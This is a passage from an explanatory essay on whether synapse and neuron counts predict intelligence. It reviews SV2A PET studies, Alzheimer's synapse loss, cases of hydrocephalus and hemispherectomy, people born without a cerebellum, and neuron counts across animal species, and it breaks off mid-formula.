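Nobody has counted the synapses of living people and compared the totals with their IQs. The closest substitute is a brain scan that estimates synaptic density. Researchers have found no reliable link between density and IQ, but the studies were so small that they could easily have missed a link as weak as the one between brain volume and IQ. The best evidence that synapses matter to mental ability comes from people who are losing them.

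### How a PET scan estimates synaptic density

Positron emission tomography (PET) shows where a radioactive substance, called a tracer, collects in the body. To estimate synaptic density, researchers use a tracer that binds to SV2A, a protein in the walls of vesicles. Vesicles are tiny sacs in the terminal, the sending side of a synapse, and they store the chemicals one neuron releases to signal to another. Tissue with more terminals should hold more tracer.

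The researcher injects a very small dose of tracer into a vein and scans the brain for about 90 minutes. Detectors around the head pick up gamma rays from the tracer's decay, and a computer works out where they came from. Blood samples show how much tracer is reaching the brain. From these measurements, the researcher calculates how much tracer the tissue would hold, relative to the blood, once the two had reached a balance. Some tracer sticks to fats and other material instead of SV2A. To correct for this, the researcher divides the result for gray matter by the result for a patch of white matter that has almost no synapses:

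density ratio = tracer in gray matter ÷ tracer in white matter

A ratio of 3.4 means the gray matter holds 3.4 times as much tracer as the white matter. The ratio does not give the number of synapses per cubic millimetre, and it is even less informative about the total number, which depends on volume as well as density. If two women have the same synapse density but one has 20 percent more gray matter, she also has 20 percent more synapses.

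*Synaptic changes in psychiatric and neurological disorders* (Howes, Marcinkowska and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 50 clinical studies that used such tracers. The readings are fairly stable. Repeated scans of the same person usually differ by less than 10 percent, and looking at a visual display does not change the result. But the white matter patch contains a little SV2A, and about 14 percent of the protein may be in mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. The main check of the tracer signal against a standard synapse marker in brain tissue used one baboon.

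### Synapses without SV2A

Researchers have usually assumed that every synapse carries SV2A. In *SV2A is expressed in synapse subpopulations in mouse and human brain*, Wong, Qiu and colleagues (2025) traced this assumption through more than 60 papers and found that most relied on two sources. The older one, from 1994, measured gene activity in rat brains at too low a resolution to show individual synapses.

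Wong's team used fluorescent antibodies to label SV2A and other synaptic proteins in tissue from seven mice and three people. In the human samples, all from the temporal cortex, SV2A appeared at only 30 percent of the receiving sites of excitatory synapses, which make the next neuron more likely to fire. It appeared at 23 percent of those sites at inhibitory synapses, which make the next neuron less likely to fire. By this count, most synapses lack the protein, so the tracer misses them.

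The share was higher on the sending side, where 67 percent of the terminals that contained synaptophysin, the standard laboratory marker, also had SV2A. But the team found only 21 spots of synaptophysin per 100 square micrometres of tissue, compared with 74 receiving sites. The standard marker would therefore also miss most synapses, which suggests that part of the shortfall comes from the counting method. For example, one terminal can serve several receiving sites.

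Although SV2A marks only some synapses, it could still rank people correctly by synapse count if that share were the same in everyone, but nobody knows whether it is. If 25 percent of one man's synapses and 30 percent of another's carried the protein, the second man's signal would be a fifth stronger even if both had the same number of synapses. The amount of SV2A in each synapse can also change, and mice that lack the protein have a normal number of synapses.

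*From clinical phenotypes to molecular precision* (2026) reports that in patients with progressive supranuclear palsy, a brain disease that affects balance and eye movements, the tracer signal corresponded to the levels of SV2A and synaptophysin in brain tissue after death. This is somewhat reassuring, but both proteins are on the sending side of the synapse, so the comparison does not show how many receiving sites the tracer misses.

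### Synaptic density and IQ

*Whole brain grey matter synaptic terminal density, age and intellectual functioning* (Onwordi, Whitehurst and colleagues, 2026) compared density with IQ directly, using scans of 43 people with schizophrenia and 26 healthy volunteers in London. The average density ratio was 3.07 in the patients and 3.43 in the volunteers, a difference of about 10 percent, or 0.64 standard deviations.

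The team estimated current IQ with four parts of a standard intelligence test. To estimate each person's IQ before any illness, they used a reading test of irregularly spelled words, which people can often still pronounce after other abilities have declined. The patients scored about 10 points lower on current IQ and 8 points lower on the reading-based estimate.

Within each group, though, people with denser synapses did not score reliably higher. Not everyone had taken the tests, so the samples for these comparisons were smaller:

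| Group | Correlation with current IQ | Correlation with reading-based IQ |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy volunteers | 0.30 (20 people) | 0.04 (21 people) |
| People with schizophrenia | −0.23 (25 people) | 0.06 (33 people) |
| Both groups together | 0.11 (45 people) | 0.15 (54 people) |

None of these correlations was statistically significant, even after adjusting for age and medication. Separate analyses of the frontal and temporal lobes also found no significant correlations.

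The team had planned the study to detect a correlation of 0.6, far stronger than the link between brain volume and IQ. A study of 20 people has an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation only if its true value is at least 0.59. With all 45 people, the true value would have to be at least 0.41. If synapse density correlated with IQ at 0.24, as brain volume does, a study of 20 people would give a significant result only about 17 percent of the time. A study would need about 134 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that correlation.

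The confidence interval for the healthy volunteers is wide, from about −0.16 to 0.66. Onwordi and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed a weak link, so their conclusion that density is "unrelated" to intelligence is too strong. A very strong link is unlikely, because the same scans did detect a correlation of −0.55 between density and age among the volunteers.

The difference between the groups does not show that density affects IQ either. Even if density had a correlation of 0.24 with IQ, due entirely to its effect on IQ, a gap of 0.64 standard deviations in density would lower the patients' average IQ by only 0.64 × 0.24 × 15, or 2.3 points. Most of the 10-point IQ gap would need another explanation.

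Two earlier teams reported that schizophrenia patients with denser synapses did better on some mental tests. Onwordi and colleagues point out that the two teams calculated 155 correlations in total, of which only five were significant. Chance alone would produce about eight at the usual threshold.

### Switching between tasks

Synapse density may matter more for some abilities than for others. *The relationship between SV2A levels, neural activity, and cognitive function* (Shatalina, Onwordi and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 25 healthy adults. In one task, the volunteers saw a letter and a number together. They had to decide whether the letter was a vowel if the pair was green, or whether the number was odd or even if it was blue. People respond more slowly just after the colour changes, and the extra time is called the switch cost.

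Volunteers with denser synapses tended to have a lower switch cost. Density in six brain regions together accounted for 45 percent of the variance in switch cost among the 22 people with usable data. A second task tested working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a short time. Volunteers had to say whether each letter matched the one shown one or two letters earlier. Synapse density did not predict how well they did on this task.

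The figure of 45 percent is probably too high. The team fitted a model with six regions to 22 people, and a flexible model can fit some of the random variation in a small sample. The same method appeared to explain 11 percent of the variance in the memory task, but randomly shuffled data usually gave a fit at least that good. The switching result passed the same test, with a p-value of 0.022, but another team would need to repeat it with more people before it could be relied on.

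Even if the finding holds up, a shorter delay on one task is not the same as a higher IQ, and IQ tests commonly measure working memory too. The two London studies also recruited through the same project, so some volunteers may have taken part in both. Shatalina and colleagues suggest that dense connections could help the brain switch quickly between patterns of activity, whereas working memory may depend more on sustaining a pattern, but they did not test this explanation.

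### Synapse loss in Alzheimer's disease

The link between synapses and mental ability is much clearer in Alzheimer's disease. Mecca, O'Dell and colleagues (2022), in *Synaptic density and cognitive performance in Alzheimer's disease*, scanned 45 people in the early stages of the disease. Those with lower synaptic density did worse overall and in each of five areas of mental ability. Synaptic density also predicted performance better than gray matter volume did.

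The losses can be large. *SV2A PET imaging in human neurodegenerative diseases* (Bavarsad and Grinberg, 2024) describes an early comparison of 10 patients with 11 healthy people. In the hippocampus, a region essential for forming new memories, the patients' SV2A signal was 41 percent lower and their volume only 22 percent lower. Patients with a weaker signal there had poorer memory for events.

Studies of brains after death support the same conclusion. *Synaptic density patterns in early Alzheimer's disease assessed by independent component analysis* reports that these studies found that synapse loss matches the severity of mental decline better than other signs of the disease do. This could help explain how some people had severe dementia despite a normal number of neocortical neurons. However, Mecca and colleagues note that before PET scans became available, researchers had based the link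 between synapse loss and mental decline on remarkably few patients.

The pattern extends beyond Alzheimer's disease. Howes and colleagues found 24 studies on the subject, most of them of patients, and in 20 of them a weaker signal went with poorer mental performance. The studies are not fully independent, because some research groups scanned the same patients for several papers. The scans also cannot show whether synapse loss caused the decline. Isolation, for example, reduces synaptic density in animals, and people with brain disorders are often isolated. In one study, Alzheimer's patients had no significant further fall in density over 12 to 18 months, even though the disease normally gets worse.

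### Why losing synapses differs from having fewer

Losing synapses could impair a person even if healthy people with more synapses are not noticeably more intelligent. A patient who loses synapses loses particular connections that the brain has built up and adjusted over a lifetime, whereas two healthy people with different numbers of synapses may each have a complete, working set.

A postman's knowledge of a route he has walked for 30 years depends on which of his neurons connect to which, and how strongly. If Alzheimer's disease destroys enough of those connections, he gets lost. His neighbour may always have had 10 percent fewer synapses than he had before the disease, but she can still find her way around because she learned the streets with the synapses she had. Replacing the postman's lost synapses with the same number in random places would not restore his knowledge of the route.

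Synapse density also varies much less among healthy people than it falls in Alzheimer's disease. Among Onwordi and colleagues' healthy volunteers, the standard deviation of the density ratio was about 13 percent of the average, and some of that came from age and measurement error. The Alzheimer's patients' loss of 41 percent in the hippocampus was about three times as large. A brain might work well across the normal range of density and fail only well below it, in which case density would predict ability among patients but hardly at all among healthy people.

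The link in patients may also partly reflect how far the disease has advanced overall. Alzheimer's disease destroys synapses, but it also kills neurons and causes abnormal proteins to build up in the brain. Patients with fewer synapses are likely to have more of this other damage, and a correlation cannot separate its effects from those of synapse loss.

### Children lose synapses as they learn

Healthy children also lose a large share of their synapses as their abilities grow. The neurologist Peter Huttenlocher used an electron microscope to count synapses in the frontal cortex of people who had died at different ages. In 1979, he reported that density peaked between ages one and two, at about 50 percent above the adult average, and then declined until about age 16.

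In 2011, Zdravko Petanjek and colleagues found an even longer decline. They counted dendritic spines, the small knobs on a neuron's branches where most excitatory synapses form. In the prefrontal cortex, which helps with planning and self-control, children had two to three times as many spines per length of branch as adults. The number kept falling through people's twenties.

The brain first produces more synapses than it will keep, then removes many of them, partly according to how much they are used. This removal is called pruning. Synapse density falls faster than the total number because the brain is still growing. A two-year-old's brain is already about four fifths of its adult size, so its volume grows by only about a quarter after that. If density falls by a third over the same period, the total still drops by about 17 percent.

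Over the same years, the child learns to read, do arithmetic and follow an argument, and can answer far more test questions by the end. IQ scores don't show this improvement because each child is scored against others of the same age, so the average is 100 at both six and sixteen.

Toddlers can have more synapses than an adult and still be unable to do most of an adult intelligence test. Someone who defends the threshold claim against the example of newborns by counting synapses therefore faces the same problem with toddlers.

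It is less certain that pruning itself makes children more capable, because they also gain experience, strengthen the synapses they keep and develop faster nerve fibres. Computer models suggest that removing connections can speed up learning and save energy, but children could also improve mainly for other reasons while the brain removes connections it does not use. In adults, learning involves both growing new synapses and losing old ones.

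### Sparser branching and higher scores

If pruning improves the brain, adults with sparser connections might score higher on intelligence tests. Genç, Fraenz and colleagues (2018) found some evidence for this in *Diffusion markers of dendritic density and arborization in gray matter*. They used a type of MRI that tracks the movement of water. The branches of neurons restrict the water inside them, so researchers can use its movement to estimate how densely the branches fill the tissue and how widely they spread in different directions.

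The team scanned 259 healthy people aged 18 to 40 and tested them on completing visual patterns. People with less dense branches scored slightly higher (a correlation of −0.13), and people whose branches were less spread out also scored higher (−0.21). Scores rose with cortical volume (0.20), much as studies of brain size would predict.

Genç's team repeated the analysis with 498 people from the Human Connectome Project, who had been scanned on a different machine and taken a different pattern test. The correlations with test scores were −0.10 for density, −0.15 for spread and 0.19 for cortical volume. After the team adjusted for volume, age, sex and the other brain measures, the link with density remained in both samples, but the link with spread remained only in the first. This is a useful replication on data the team had not collected, though a test by independent researchers would be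 stronger evidence.

Genç and colleagues think that sparse connections may help the brain separate signals from noise, but their scans did not measure this. Even the stronger correlation, −0.21, accounts for only about 4 percent of the variance in scores. The scans also did not count synapses. Branches and synapses are related, because Howes and colleagues list studies in which people whose branches spread more widely, including some healthy people, had a stronger SV2A signal. If this relationship holds, synaptic density should have a slightly negative correlation with IQ. Onwordi and colleagues found a positive correlation in their healthy volunteers, but they studied too few people to rule out a weak negative one.

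A person with lower density can still have more synapses in total if the cortex is large enough. Most studies in Howes and colleagues' review found no link between gray matter volume and the SV2A signal, so suppose that volume and density are independent and vary by the same percentage from person to person. If volume has a correlation of 0.20 with test scores and density has none, the total number of synapses would have a correlation of:

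0.20 ÷ √2 ≈ 0.14

If density instead has a correlation of −0.13, as Genç's team found for the branches, the result would be:

(0.20 − 0.13) ÷ √2 ≈ 0.05

A study would need about 400 people to have a good chance of detecting the first correlation and more than 3,000 to detect the second. The clinical studies in the review by Howes and colleagues had about 1,700 participants in total, many of them patients.

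## How well can people think with much less brain tissue than usual?

Disease, surgery and rare developmental faults produce much larger differences in brain size than those found among healthy people, so they can show what happens when a large part of the brain is missing. Some people who lack half of their cortex, or the whole cerebellum, hold jobs and raise families, and a few score near the average on IQ tests. Most people with losses on that scale have lasting difficulties. These cases are mainly useful for testing the claim that intelligence requires a minimum number of neurons.

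### The student with "virtually no brain"

*Is Your Brain Really Necessary?* (Lewin, 1980), an article in *Science*, describes the best-known case, a mathematics student at the University of Sheffield. Lewin heard about him from John Lorber, a British specialist in childhood hydrocephalus. In this condition, fluid builds up in the ventricles, the chambers inside the brain, and presses the surrounding tissue against the skull. Lorber said the student had an IQ of 126, a first-class degree and a normal social life. But a scan showed a layer of tissue only a millimetre or so thick, where 4.5 centimetres is normal. Lorber could not say whether the student's brain weighed 50 grams or 150; a normal brain weighs about 1,500.

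Lorber published some data on the student, as Nahm, Rousseau and Greyson (2017) point out in *Discrepancy Between Cerebral Structure and Cognitive Functioning*, although critics often object that he never published any. In a 1983 book chapter, Lorber gave the student's IQ as 130. Jackson and Lorber's *Brain and Ventricular Volume in Hydrocephalus* (1984) put his brain volume at 56 percent of normal, whereas the weights Lorber had suggested to Lewin would be only 3 to 10 percent of normal. Nahm and colleagues' interpretations call for caution, because the Society for Psychical Research funded their review and it cites writers who doubt that the brain stores all our memories, but the IQ and brain volume figures come from Lorber's own publications.

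The larger volume is also hard to reconcile with a layer one millimetre thick. A layer that thin lining a sphere 15 centimetres across would have a volume of about 70 cubic centimetres, or 5 percent of a normal brain. To hold half the volume of a normal brain, the layer would need to average more than a centimetre thick. The student's brain was probably very thin in some places and much thicker in others. Jackson and Lorber noted that their measurements included some structures besides the hemispheres, so the hemispheres may have lost a larger share of their volume than the measured total did.

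Scanners of the 1970s imaged slices about a centimetre thick and could not reliably measure a one-millimetre layer. Some sceptics said at the time that Lorber had misread the scans, according to The Irish Times' *Remarkable story of maths genius who had almost no brain*.

The student also had more symptoms than the story suggests. Lewin reported that a doctor noticed his slightly large head and referred him out of interest. But Nahm and colleagues report that he had sought medical advice at 20 about a problem with his hormonal development and began to have occasional seizures at 23.

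Lorber also chose which patients to describe. He scanned 687 people and classed 16 as extreme cases, in which fluid seemed to fill more than 90 percent of the skull. Half of the 16 had IQs of at least 100, about the same share as in the general population. However, eight people from one specialist's practice cannot establish that extreme hydrocephalus does no harm on average, and many of the others were severely disabled. Children with hydrocephalus have significantly lower IQs on average than healthy children, even when researchers exclude those who also have spina bifida, a brain injury or a tumour.

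### Compressed tissue and missing neurons

A brain that looks small on a scan may still have most of its neurons. Doctors treat hydrocephalus with a shunt, a tube that drains the excess fluid, and the brain often expands afterwards. *A New Definition for Intracranial Compliance to Evaluate Adult Hydrocephalus After Shunting* reports that the average brain volume of 15 adults rose 17 percent, from 1,051 to 1,228 millilitres, in the 18 months after the operation. Adults grow few if any new cortical neurons, so nearly all of the increase must have come from existing tissue expanding.

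Infants can recover even more. Lorber followed 54 babies whose layer of brain tissue was at most 10 millimetres thick. After treatment, 21 of them had brains that looked normal on scans. One boy's layer was 3 millimetres thick at seven weeks, and at age 10 he had an IQ of 135. Babies are born with roughly the adult number of neocortical neurons, so his brain could hardly have recovered by growing a new set. More likely, his neurons survived the pressure and then developed their connections.

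Animal experiments support this explanation, though not completely. *Oral antioxidant therapy for juvenile rats with kaolin-induced hydrocephalus* found no obvious damage to cortical neurons unless the disease had destroyed the white matter next to them. *Nonsurgical therapy for hydrocephalus* (2016) concludes that the long fibres around the ventricles suffer most of the damage. But *Identification of key molecular biomarkers involved in reactive and neurodegenerative processes* warns that damage to cortical neurons is hard to see under an ordinary microscope, so researchers may have underestimated it. *Regulation of brain fluid volumes and pressures* (2024) also notes that the cortex often fails to regain its full volume and shape, and that scar tissue replaces some of the original tissue.

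The student's case is good evidence that someone with a badly distorted brain can earn a mathematics degree, but weak evidence that someone with very few neurons can, because no one counted his neurons.

### Later reports of hydrocephalus

Defenders of Lorber's claims often cite the case of a French civil servant described in *Brain of a white-collar worker* (Feuillet, Dufour and Pelletier, 2007). He was 44, married with two children, and had come to hospital with a weak left leg. Scans showed enormous ventricles with only a thin sheet of brain around them. Doctors had put in a shunt to treat hydrocephalus when he was six months old and repaired it when he was 14.

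His IQ was 75, a score that about 95 percent of people exceed. He scored 84 on the verbal part of the test and 70 on the part that uses puzzles and patterns. He worked and raised a family with a severely distorted brain, but his IQ was 51 points below the one Lewin reported for the student. Feuillet's team did not measure his brain volume either. Feuillet estimated by eye that it was at least 50 to 75 percent below normal, as New Scientist's *Man with tiny brain shocks doctors* reported.

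A supposed third case of normal intelligence with severe hydrocephalus comes from a retracted 2012 article by De Oliveira and colleagues about hydrocephalus and the brain's resilience. Several writers have cited it. The journal's editors explained in *Retraction* (2016) that the article's brain images had not come from the authors' laboratories and that the authors had not credited their source.

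Nahm and colleagues describe a more convincing example, a 44-year-old woman with very large ventricles who had an IQ of 98, spoke seven languages and worked as an administrator for a government agency. The neurologist Joseph Masdeu, who reported her case, considers such people rare. Masdeu, Pascual and colleagues examined another patient's brain after death and found small structures on the ventricle walls that may have helped fluid drain into the blood (*Ventricular wall granulations and draining of cerebrospinal fluid in chronic giant hydrocephalus*, 2009). This extra drainage could protect the tissue from further pressure.

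### Removing or disconnecting one hemisphere

Surgery provides clearer evidence because doctors know which tissue the patient has lost. In a hemispherectomy, surgeons remove one hemisphere of the brain, or cut its connections to the rest, to stop severe epilepsy that drugs cannot control. The patient loses the use of about half the cortex but keeps the cerebellum. By Azevedo and colleagues' averages, the loss is about 8 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, or 9 percent.

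Pulsifer, Brandt and colleagues (2004), in *The Cognitive Outcome of Hemispherectomy in 71 Children*, tested patients from Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore an average of five years after surgery. Their mean IQ was 60. For 53 of them, the team also had scores from before the operation:

| Cause of the epilepsy | Patients | Mean IQ before | Mean IQ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen syndrome, a progressive inflammation of one hemisphere | 31 | 80.5 | 75.7 |
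| Cortical dysplasia, a malformation of the cortex before birth | 15 | 40.6 | 40.1 |
| Strokes or malformed blood vessels | 7 | 72.7 | 78.7 |

On average, the 53 patients lost about 2 IQ points. Scores changed by less than 15 points in 34 of them, while 11 had larger falls and 8 had larger gains. The cause of the epilepsy made far more difference than the operation. IQ is scored relative to age, so a girl whose score stays at 75 from age 9 to 15 has kept learning for six years with one working hemisphere.

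A healthy child might lose more ability from having a hemisphere removed than these children did. The surgeons removed diseased tissue, which may have been contributing little and whose seizures could disrupt the healthy side. Children with Rasmussen syndrome usually develop normally until the seizures start, so the group's average of 80.5 before surgery suggests that the disease had already lowered their scores by about 20 points. In the children with malformations, the remaining hemisphere may have been abnormal too, which would help explain why they did so poorly.

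Some patients do much better. *Reorganization of the Social Brain* (Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues, 2021) describes four adults who had undergone the operation at ages from 3 months to 20 years. The three without a working right hemisphere had an average IQ of 94. Their verbal scores averaged 100, but their perceptual reasoning scores averaged only 84. The woman without a left hemisphere had an IQ in a similar range. All four had finished high school.

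Nobody counted these adults' cortical neurons, but if they had half as many as the average person in Castro-Fonseca and colleagues' sample, they had about 5 billion. That would be fewer than nearly all healthy people in the same population have. A near-average IQ probably does not require a normal number of cortical neurons.

The four adults are not typical of patients who have had the operation, because they could travel to a laboratory, follow instructions and lie still in a scanner. Even so, they reported some trouble in everyday social life, such as having few friends or finding it hard to read other people's gestures. When Ahsan Moosa and colleagues followed up a larger group of patients in 2013, only 5 of the 24 who had reached adulthood had paid jobs. More recent results on language are encouraging. In 2022, Borne and colleagues reported on three patients with Rasmussen syndrome who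 had lost the hemisphere that normally handles it. All three could hold a simple conversation, and their verbal IQs were higher than before surgery.

### Recognizing words and faces with one hemisphere

IQ scores can hide difficulties with particular tasks. In most people, the left hemisphere is more important for recognizing words and the right for recognizing faces. In 2022, Michael Granovetter and colleagues tested whether either hemisphere alone could do both. They showed 40 people who had lost a hemisphere in childhood two words or two faces, one after the other, and asked whether they were the same.

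The patients averaged above 80 percent correct on both tasks, whichever hemisphere remained. Healthy volunteers averaged about 96 percent. Random guessing would give 50 percent, so the patients could clearly do the tasks, but a score of 80 percent means five times as many mistakes as a score of 96 percent. One explanation is crowding, in which words and faces compete for the same tissue and the brain may handle both less well.

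Even a smaller operation can have a lasting effect. *Functional Resilience of the Neural Visual Recognition System Post-Pediatric Occipitotemporal Resection* (2024) examined people who had part of the visual recognition area on one side of the brain removed in childhood. As a group, they had difficulty recognizing faces and objects but not words. The researchers suggest that recognizing faces and objects normally relies on both hemispheres, whereas recognizing words relies mainly on one.

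### The effect of age

*Adaptive Neuroplastic Responses in Early and Late Hemispherectomized Monkeys* notes that both infants and adults can improve after losing a hemisphere, but that people who lose it early usually improve more. Whatever their age at surgery, patients cannot see one half of their visual field, and the hand opposite the lost hemisphere stays weak and clumsy.

Language can be slow to recover. *Language after Hemispherotomy in Rasmussen Syndrome* (Varadkar and Tisdall, 2016) summarizes a Paris study of six children who had surgery on the dominant left hemisphere between the ages of 4 and 8. Four already had serious language problems beforehand. Their understanding of speech took from 3 to more than 8 years to return to the normal range, and they remained weak at judging grammar, repeating words and producing sentences. Adults who lose much of the left hemisphere to a stroke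 often never regain fluent speech.

The earliest losses happen before birth, as in hemihydranencephaly, where one hemisphere never develops properly, usually because its blood supply fails. *Hemihydranencephaly* (Pavone, Nigro and colleagues, 2013) finds that severe intellectual disability and delayed language are uncommon among reported cases. Nahm and colleagues describe a 36-year-old man who lacked nearly all of his left hemisphere. He spoke normally and worked in security, and doctors discovered the absence only when they scanned him for headaches. Medical journals may overrepresent people like him, because a normal life with one hemisphere makes a more striking report than a life with disability.

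Early surgery does not guarantee a good result, because a young brain can reorganize only if the remaining tissue is healthy enough to take over the functions of what was removed. In Pulsifer and colleagues' study, the children with malformed cortex had surgery earlier than those with Rasmussen syndrome, at an average age of 4.6 rather than 9.2, but ended with IQs about 36 points lower.

### People born without a cerebellum

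The most extreme cases by neuron count are people born without a cerebellum, which normally holds about 80 percent of the brain's neurons. If the rest of the brain is normal, such a person has about 17 billion neurons instead of 86 billion.

Feng Yu and colleagues described a 24-year-old woman in the journal *Brain* in 2015. She had gone to a hospital in China because of dizziness and nausea, and scans showed fluid where her cerebellum should have been. She had not spoken intelligibly until she was 6 or walked on her own until she was 7, and she had never run or jumped. As an adult, she walked unsteadily and slurred her speech, but she understood what people said to her. She was married and had a daughter. Her doctors judged her intellectual impairment mild.

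An American, Jonathan Keleher, also grew up without a cerebellum. He was late to walk and talk, but in his thirties he lived independently and had an office job. The neurologist Jeremy Schmahmann, who studied him, believes the cerebellum helps coordinate thought and emotion as well as movement. Adults whose cerebellum is damaged can have trouble with planning, language and emotional control.

Older accounts claimed that people could lack a cerebellum without any symptoms. In 1994, the neuroscientist Mitchell Glickstein found that these accounts were based on people whom doctors had examined only after death. In every case with good evidence from the person's lifetime, the person had serious problems with movement.

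Children with hydranencephaly have almost the opposite condition. They lack most of both hemispheres but usually have a cerebellum. They could have more neurons in total than the woman in China, because a normal cerebellum alone holds about as many neurons as Lent's group found in the whole brains of healthy older women. Yet these children are profoundly disabled, and many show only faint signs of awareness.

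Nobody has counted the neurons of people with either condition, and a cerebellum that develops without normal hemispheres may well be smaller than usual. Even so, any threshold based on the total number of neurons in the brain has a serious problem, because a person with a fifth of the usual number can talk and raise a child, while a child with several times as many as that person may be unable to talk. A threshold based on the cortex alone would avoid this objection.

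### Spare capacity and reorganization

Lorber thought that the brain must have a lot of spare capacity, as the kidneys and liver do. People can live normally after donating a kidney because the other one already does the same job. Parts of the brain may be redundant in a similar way. Patients generally seem to keep their memories after losing a hemisphere, which would make sense if both sides stored much of the same information. However, Nahm and colleagues found no peer-reviewed study that specifically examined how patients kept memories of their own lives.

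In reorganization, by contrast, the remaining tissue takes on new work. The children in Paris needed years to recover their understanding of speech. If the right hemisphere had been a complete spare for the left, they should have recovered much sooner. Instead, their brains seem to have been able to relearn language, but only over years of childhood.

Neither process fully makes up for the missing tissue. Even the patients who do best tend to have a weak hand, a smaller field of view or more trouble with faces. These problems may not be noticeable during an ordinary day at an office, and a standard IQ test doesn't measure most of them.

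People also cope far less well when they lose the same brain structure on both sides. In 1953, a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus from both hemispheres of Henry Molaison, an American with severe epilepsy. His IQ remained above average, but for the rest of his life he could form almost no lasting memories of new events. He lost far less tissue than a child who loses a hemisphere, but he had no intact hippocampus left to take over.

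## Does neuron count rank animals by intelligence?

Neuron counts rank animals by intelligence only roughly, and the ranking depends on which neurons we count. An African elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, but only a third as many in the cerebral cortex. Counting cortical neurons, or their equivalent in birds, gives a more plausible order than brain mass or total neurons, and probably puts humans at the top. But ravens match chimpanzees on many tests despite having about a fifth as many of these neurons, and honeybees can learn simple abstract rules without a cortex.

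### Comparing animals that cannot take the same test

No single test works for every species the way an IQ test works for people. Researchers instead give animals specific problems, and an animal can fail one because of its senses, its body or a lack of interest. In the mirror test, for example, a researcher puts a mark on an animal's head and watches whether the animal uses a mirror to investigate it. Many chimpanzees pass, but in a 2006 study of three Asian elephants at the Bronx Zoo, only one touched the mark with her trunk. The other two may not have recognized themselves, or they may not have cared about a spot of paint, since elephants often cover themselves in dust and mud.

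Another common test of self-control uses a transparent tube with food inside. The animal must suppress its first impulse to push at the front and instead reach in through an open end. In 2016, Can Kabadayi and colleagues found that ravens did about as well as chimpanzees. A year later, the team tested four species of parrot, which did much worse. Yet parrots are good at many other problems and have about as many neurons as crows. The team questioned whether the tube test was a good measure of self-control.

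Researchers have also tested some species far more than others. Elephants have good long-term memories and can cooperate. In a 2011 experiment, two elephants had to pull both ends of a rope at the same time to bring food within reach, and they learned to wait for a partner before pulling. But according to *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals*, they are less able than chimpanzees to use tools or recognize themselves in mirrors.

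Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues acknowledge in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (2014) that the abilities of long-finned pilot whales are unknown. Bottlenose dolphins, which are relatives of pilot whales, can understand symbols and pick the smaller of two quantities. The neuroscientist Paul Manger doubts that dolphins are unusually intelligent, partly because they have not passed the hardest tests of tracking a hidden object.

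The evidence for crows is stronger. Wild New Caledonian crows make tools to pull insects out of wood. In 2020, Simone Pika and colleagues gave eight hand-raised ravens a set of tests designed for apes. At four months old, the ravens did about as well as adult chimpanzees and orangutans on most of the tests, though not on the spatial ones.

### Brain mass and the encephalization quotient

The table compares six animals by brain mass, brain mass relative to body mass, total neurons and cortical neurons. The EQ column adjusts for body mass in a second way. Body masses are typical values for each species. Both whales have two figures for cortical neurons because different counting methods give different results.

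| Animal | Brain mass | Share of body mass | EQ | All neurons | Cortical neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.5 kg | 2% | 7.4 | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 0.1% | 1.3 | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Long-finned pilot whale | 3.6 kg | 0.3% | 2.4 | unknown | 37 or about 3.5 billion |
| Northern minke whale | 2.7 kg | 0.04% | 0.6 | 57 billion | 12.8 or 3.2 billion |
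| Raven | 14 g | 1% | 1 | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion (bird equivalent) |
| Honeybee | 1 mg | 1% | – | 1 million | none |

By brain mass, the elephant and both whales rank above humans, and the raven ranks far below a cow, whose brain weighs more than 400 grams. Dividing brain mass by body mass moves humans to the top of this table, but this ratio favours small animals. A mouse's brain is about as large a share of its body as a human's, and a treeshrew's share is about four times as large.

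The psychologist Harry Jerison introduced the encephalization quotient (EQ) to deal with this problem. It compares an animal's brain with that of a typical mammal of the same body mass:

EQ = brain mass ÷ (0.12 × body mass^(2/3))

Both masses are in grams. The exponent of two thirds means that a mammal eight times as heavy as another should have a brain four times as heavy. The formula predicts a brain of 204 grams for a 70-kilogram man. The average brain in Azevedo and colleagues' study weighed 1,509 grams, which gives an EQ of 7.4. For a 5,000-kilogram elephant, the formula predicts about 3,500 grams, so a brain of 4,619 grams gives an EQ of 1.3.

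Humans have the highest EQ of any species, which helped make the measure popular. EQ ranks the intelligence of other species less accurately. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) notes that the elephant's EQ is similar to that of a camel or a squirrel. Capuchin monkeys also have higher EQs than great apes, although apes behave more flexibly.

EQ also changes with things that have little to do with the brain. If the man in the example gained 30 kilograms of fat, his EQ would fall from 7.4 to 5.8, but he would be no less intelligent. Published values also differ because researchers use different body masses and formulas. *Aging*, a review of what elephants can teach us about growing old, gives the elephant's EQ as about 2.0. The formula is based on mammals, so it gives only a rough value for the raven and would make little sense for a bee.

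### The elephant's cerebellum

The African elephant is another counterexample to a threshold based on total neurons, which might seem a better measure than mass because neurons process information and much of the rest of the brain supports them. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues dissolved the brain of an adult male and counted the nuclei. They found 257 billion neurons, of which 251 billion were in the cerebellum. The cortex weighed more than twice as much as a human cortex but had only 5.6 billion neurons.

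Most mammals have about four neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, but the elephant had 45. The extra neurons may help to control the trunk, which contains about 90,000 bundles of muscle fibres, according to *Larger brains and relatively smaller cerebella in Asian elephants*. They may also process the very low sounds that elephants use to communicate over long distances. No recordings of these neurons directly support either explanation.

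### Herculano-Houzel's case for cortical neurons

Suzana Herculano-Houzel argues that an animal's cognitive ability depends mainly on the absolute number of neurons in its cortex, whatever the size of its brain or body. This applies a version of the proportional claim to species instead of individual people. By her team's counts, humans have about 16 billion cortical neurons, gorillas and orangutans 8 to 9 billion, chimpanzees 6 to 7 billion, baboons 2.9 billion and rhesus macaques 1.7 billion. That order fits most people's impression of how intelligent these animals are.

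Her explanation for the human lead begins with the way brains grow in evolution. In most mammals, species with more cortical neurons also have larger neurons, so the cortex grows much faster than the count. In primates, neurons stay almost the same size. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, describe the relationship with two formulas:

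cortical mass in non-primates ∝ neurons^1.576

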